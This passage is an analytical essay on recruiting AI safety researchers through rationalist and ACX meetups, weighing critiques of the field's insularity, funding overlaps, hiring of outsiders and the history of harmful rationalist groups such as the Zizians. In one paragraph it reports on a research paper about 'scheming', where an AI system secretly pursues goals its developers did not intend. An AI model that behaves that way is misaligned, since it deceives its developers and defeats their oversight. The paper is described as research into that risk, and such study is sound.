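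When meetup organisers talk about "recruiting", they often just mean getting more people to come. In 2022 the LessWrong team brought organisers to Berkeley for a retreat. In *Rationality Meetup Organizers Retreat*, the Dallas organiser nomagicpill recalled that the first full day included sessions on defining a group's purpose, recruiting and advertising, and making newcomers welcome enough to stay. AI safety came up in conversation, along with unrelated topics such as sushi and Russian translation.

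nomagicpill went home wanting to recruit from "interesting sources" so that the Dallas group would contain more interesting people. The model was a "scene", such as a startup incubator or the Viennese café where Freud and Trotsky were regulars, in which people work on different projects, compete a little and learn from those with more experience. AI safety was not the aim. But a group like that might well be better at producing safety researchers than one that set out to recruit them, since newcomers would have a reason to keep coming and experienced people would be there to help.

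Social aims and recruiting are therefore easier to combine than they might seem. Shlegeris relied on conversation, which is what people at meetups want, and the Houston organiser only had to introduce people. Problems are more likely if attendees suspect that a friendly stranger is assessing them for a job, particularly in a small group where they can't easily talk to someone else.

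## Does recruiting through this community make AI safety insular?

Critics of AI safety often describe it as a closed circle, and two essays from autumn 2026 are especially hostile versions of this charge. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argued that the loudest warnings about AI come from one internet subculture, and that people from it staff the AI labs, the safety institutes and the philanthropic organisations around them. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, went further and called everyone else in the field "a smokescreen" for a core group around Yudkowsky.

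Both are right that Yudkowsky has been very influential. Gyges reproduces a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited him with getting many people interested in advanced AI and helping DeepMind to find funding. But the people he influenced are not necessarily members of his community. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, university groups came well ahead of both Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a Berkeley core and its cover. Gyges also overstates the case at least once. The essay accuses Yudkowsky of favouring a risk of nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere on Earth, but the *Time* passage it reproduces is about large training runs. The word "cult" rests partly on an opinion posted by an OpenAI employee, who also called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers.

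The two essays are mainly about the Bay Area and the organisations connected to it, and what is true there may not be true of a monthly meetup in Ann Arbor.

### A narrow group of readers

People who decide which AI dangers count as catastrophic will probably overlook some dangers to people unlike themselves. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique concerned with anti-Black racism, describes AI safety as a "dynamic, yet insular" community that grew up mainly outside universities. It criticizes AI companies for designing their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with the communities affected. It also draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field's ideas through transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism to a second wave of eugenics.

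The argument from ancestry seems the weaker of the two. A programmer can worry about losing control of an AI system without holding any view on eugenics, and an idea's history doesn't determine whether it is correct. The complaint about consultation would apply even if the field had no such history.

There is good evidence that the community is demographically narrow. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's essay, cites a LessWrong survey in which 87% of respondents were male. ACX meetups have a similar share of men, and in the EA Survey, people who credit the blog were skewed by ethnicity as well as sex.

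Hosts advertise the meetups openly and welcome people who dislike the blog, but the invitation mostly reaches its existing readers. Some of the gender skew would exist even without the rationalists, since most programmers are men.

Other recruiting routes are narrow in different ways. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, much of the credit given to EA groups went to those at a few famous universities. ACX meetups are open to people of any age or education, including a programmer in Bozeman who never attended Stanford. Meetups may therefore widen the field by geography and background without making it any less male.

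AI safety researchers also work mostly apart from others who study AI's harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who focus more on present-day harms such as discrimination, mostly collaborate within their own groups, with fragile links between the two. This finding is about published research, and the two groups might have separated over methods and subject matter even if they had recruited from the same places.

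### Agreement among people who already agreed

Someone who finds the case for AI risk weak is unlikely to spend years reading LessWrong, and even less likely to take a pay cut to work on AI safety. People who do both mostly accepted the case beforehand, so their agreement is little evidence that it is sound.

Suppose 10,000 people hear the arguments, and 6% change careers if the arguments are good, or 3% if they are bad. A pollster who then surveys the field will find 600 worried people in the first case and 300 in the second, but in both cases nearly everyone surveyed will be worried. Knowing how many people rejected the arguments, and why, would be much more useful, but those people are not in the field to be surveyed.

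Duncan makes a similar point about a recent warning from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the odds above one in ten within ten years. Coxon left two months before some equity would have vested, which is good evidence of sincerity. Duncan argues that the public needs to understand the community behind such warnings before deciding how seriously to take them. That is reasonable, but Coxon had also spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and belonging to this community is no reason to ignore what he learned there.

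Shared assumptions can affect research as well as opinion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper treats the risk as serious but raises the concern that a small, tight-knit group of researchers produces most of the evidence and might read too much into it. It compares their work to studies of ape language about 50 years ago, by researchers who badly wanted the apes to talk.

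*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues more broadly that building a community and producing knowledge sustain each other in this field. The same community advises students on careers, hosts the forums where researchers post their results, makes the forecasts and awards the prizes. The study covers online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but not meetups, and the student in its opening example gets involved through a university club.

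Most fields select for believers to some extent. Few people become cancer researchers without first thinking cancer matters. But oncologists have to convince many doctors who had no prior stake in their results, and AI safety has had less of this kind of checking.

ACX meetups could expose safety researchers to a little informed disagreement. Many of the blog's readers don't identify with EA or LessWrong, so a researcher at a meetup has a decent chance of meeting somebody who knows the arguments and thinks they are wrong. Shlegeris sought out such people in 2019, though mainly to change their minds. Most of the filtering probably happens later, when people decide whether to apply for jobs. A sceptic who never applies has no effect on the balance of opinion in the field unless someone from the meetup raises the objection at work.

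Agreement from academics with established careers elsewhere is probably a better check. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics until recently dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, now calls it a "super, super hot topic". But academics have incentives too. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

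### Friends, funders and employers

In the Bay Area, a researcher's friends, landlord, funder and next employer may all belong to the same group of a few hundred people. Someone who publicly attacks a popular research programme could then risk losing friends, housing and funding as well as a job.

Transformer documents much of this overlap. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million towards work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of EA-linked donors also pays for much of the field's training, including MATS. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, came from frontier labs, and METR has hired former staff of Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and another EA-linked funder. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which Transformer disclosed in the article.

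According to Huxiu's summary of Duncan's essay, evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to one core circle of 40 to 50 acquaintances. Transformer's reporting supports the overlap but doesn't give the circle's size, so the figure needs better evidence. Duncan's proposed remedies, which include compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside oversight, don't depend on that figure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers document their work and publish the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders can challenge a claim without trusting its author.

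It is harder to show that dissenters suffer for it. One of Transformer's sources asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, but this was a former OpenAI employee describing how the company's communications and legal staff vetted papers, so the pressure came from an employer with products to sell rather than from a social circle. Some insiders also disagree in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model) "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Krueger criticised LessWrong's habits on the site itself. But both men are well established, and a newcomer hoping for a first grant may be more careful.

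The effect of already knowing someone is clearest in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew for his new team was "just so much easier". When a stranger applied, his reaction was "Well, now I have to vet you." This is one person hiring for one small team, but most small employers probably feel the same incentive. Some online spaces are selective too. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more exclusive offshoot of LessWrong, researchers have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

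Local meetups have little of this overlap, since people who see each other once a month in an Ottawa pub do not usually share a funder. If employers prefer people they know, open meetups could even make hiring fairer by helping strangers become acquaintances, at least in cities where someone at the meetup knows the field.

### Trying to get in from outside

Some employers say outsiders can get in without years in the community. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran for 80,000 Hours. Several of the 38 leaders who answered said a fellowship or a course from the training organisation BlueDot could give a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background for most jobs outside technical research. They strongly advised applicants to publish their work, which lets a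 stranger judge it. But they also advised people to attend events and get to know others, especially in Washington. These are employers' stated preferences, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many of their hires they already knew.

In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) recalled finishing a highly selective pre-university fellowship, then applying to programmes for six months without success. Clay argued that most entry programmes train researchers, and that their alumni find it easier to demonstrate "value alignment" (sharing an employer's priorities), even when they apply for jobs that involve no research. An experienced manager who has never attended such a programme may therefore lose out to a former research fellow. Clay was writing about fellowships and barely discussed meetups.

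A more direct test came in May 2026, when a former Google employee who organises for EA in San Francisco posted an appeal on LinkedIn to laid-off tech workers. The post brought 27 requests for a call within a day. According to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, the organiser expected to advise people who already cared about AI risk, but many needed an introduction to the subject. Some had worked in trust and safety, the part of a tech company that deals with abuse of its products, and assumed AI safety was the same thing. Even technical people found the guides and job boards confusing.

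The organiser concluded that it was hard to bring someone to the level of conviction employers may want "without a longtermist/EA lens", though parenthood or an independent interest in books on AI could also lead to it. This is one person's impression from about 11 completed calls, but it supports the worry that employers select for a worldview as well as skill. The organiser also thought conviction mattered most in research and least in operations.

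By July at least five people had applied to BlueDot, a mid-career programme manager had won a place on a security residency, and a candidate for an operations job had reached the late interview stages. The organiser had also made five personal introductions. A stranger can start with a LinkedIn advertisement but may still need an introduction.

Competition explains some of the rejections. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's, so most applicants would be rejected even if personal connections played no part in selection.

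### High-control groups

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), the rationalist Ozy Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen groups in the rationalist community that developed very strange beliefs. Some of the groups did serious harm. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with such groups. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, staff lived together, socialised mostly with each other and went through hours of psychological "debugging". Some teams came to believe in demons, while teams that worked on practical projects stayed fairly normal.

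The most notorious group is the Zizians, whom Duncan, Brennan, and Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, all link to six deaths. This doesn't mean the group murdered six people. Ian Leslie wrote in The Ruffian that a gun battle with border agents in Vermont left one agent and one Zizian dead, so Huxiu's summary goes too far in saying the group caused at least six killings.

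Important cases are also unresolved. In June, ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged a Zizians member with killing her parents in 2022. In September, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reported that the defendant in the border agent's death could face execution if convicted.

Brennan thinks the community's ideas contributed to its harmful groups. Yudkowsky's early essays implied that readers could learn to think much better and help decide humanity's future, which appealed to some people in desperate circumstances. Rationalists also admire people who act on their conclusions even when the action is unusual, which is dangerous if the conclusion is wrong. Members of the harmful groups were also isolated from critics, spent very long hours discussing each other's psychology, and often depended on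 one group for work, housing and friends. Brennan describes Yudkowsky as uninvolved in building the community and uninterested in running a cult, which counts against Gyges's picture.

An ordinary ACX meetup has almost none of these features. People talk for an afternoon, sometimes about AI, and go home to jobs and friends elsewhere. People can also be radicalised without attending a meetup. Leslie noted that one of the accused had read the alleged leader's blog but never met her. A meetup could still be someone's first step towards a more intense group in Berkeley, but Brennan's account doesn't show how often that happens.

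It is also unclear whether rationalists produce more such groups than other people do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional", because a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more attention than an ordinary one. To test this, somebody would have to count the abusive groups in a comparable population, such as the Bay Area's therapy and self-improvement circles. Without that count, half a dozen could be unusually many or about average.

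Brennan's advice about jobs applies more directly to meetups. Some people become convinced that AI may end humanity, discover that they can't get a job preventing it, and attach themselves to any project that seems to offer them a role. Brennan wants the community to be honest about people's chances and to stop treating lives spent on other things as pointless. If a recruiter persuades 20 people at a meetup and the field will hire only one of them, the recruiter has some responsibility for the other 19. One former resident of an early rationalist group house learned to program there and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.
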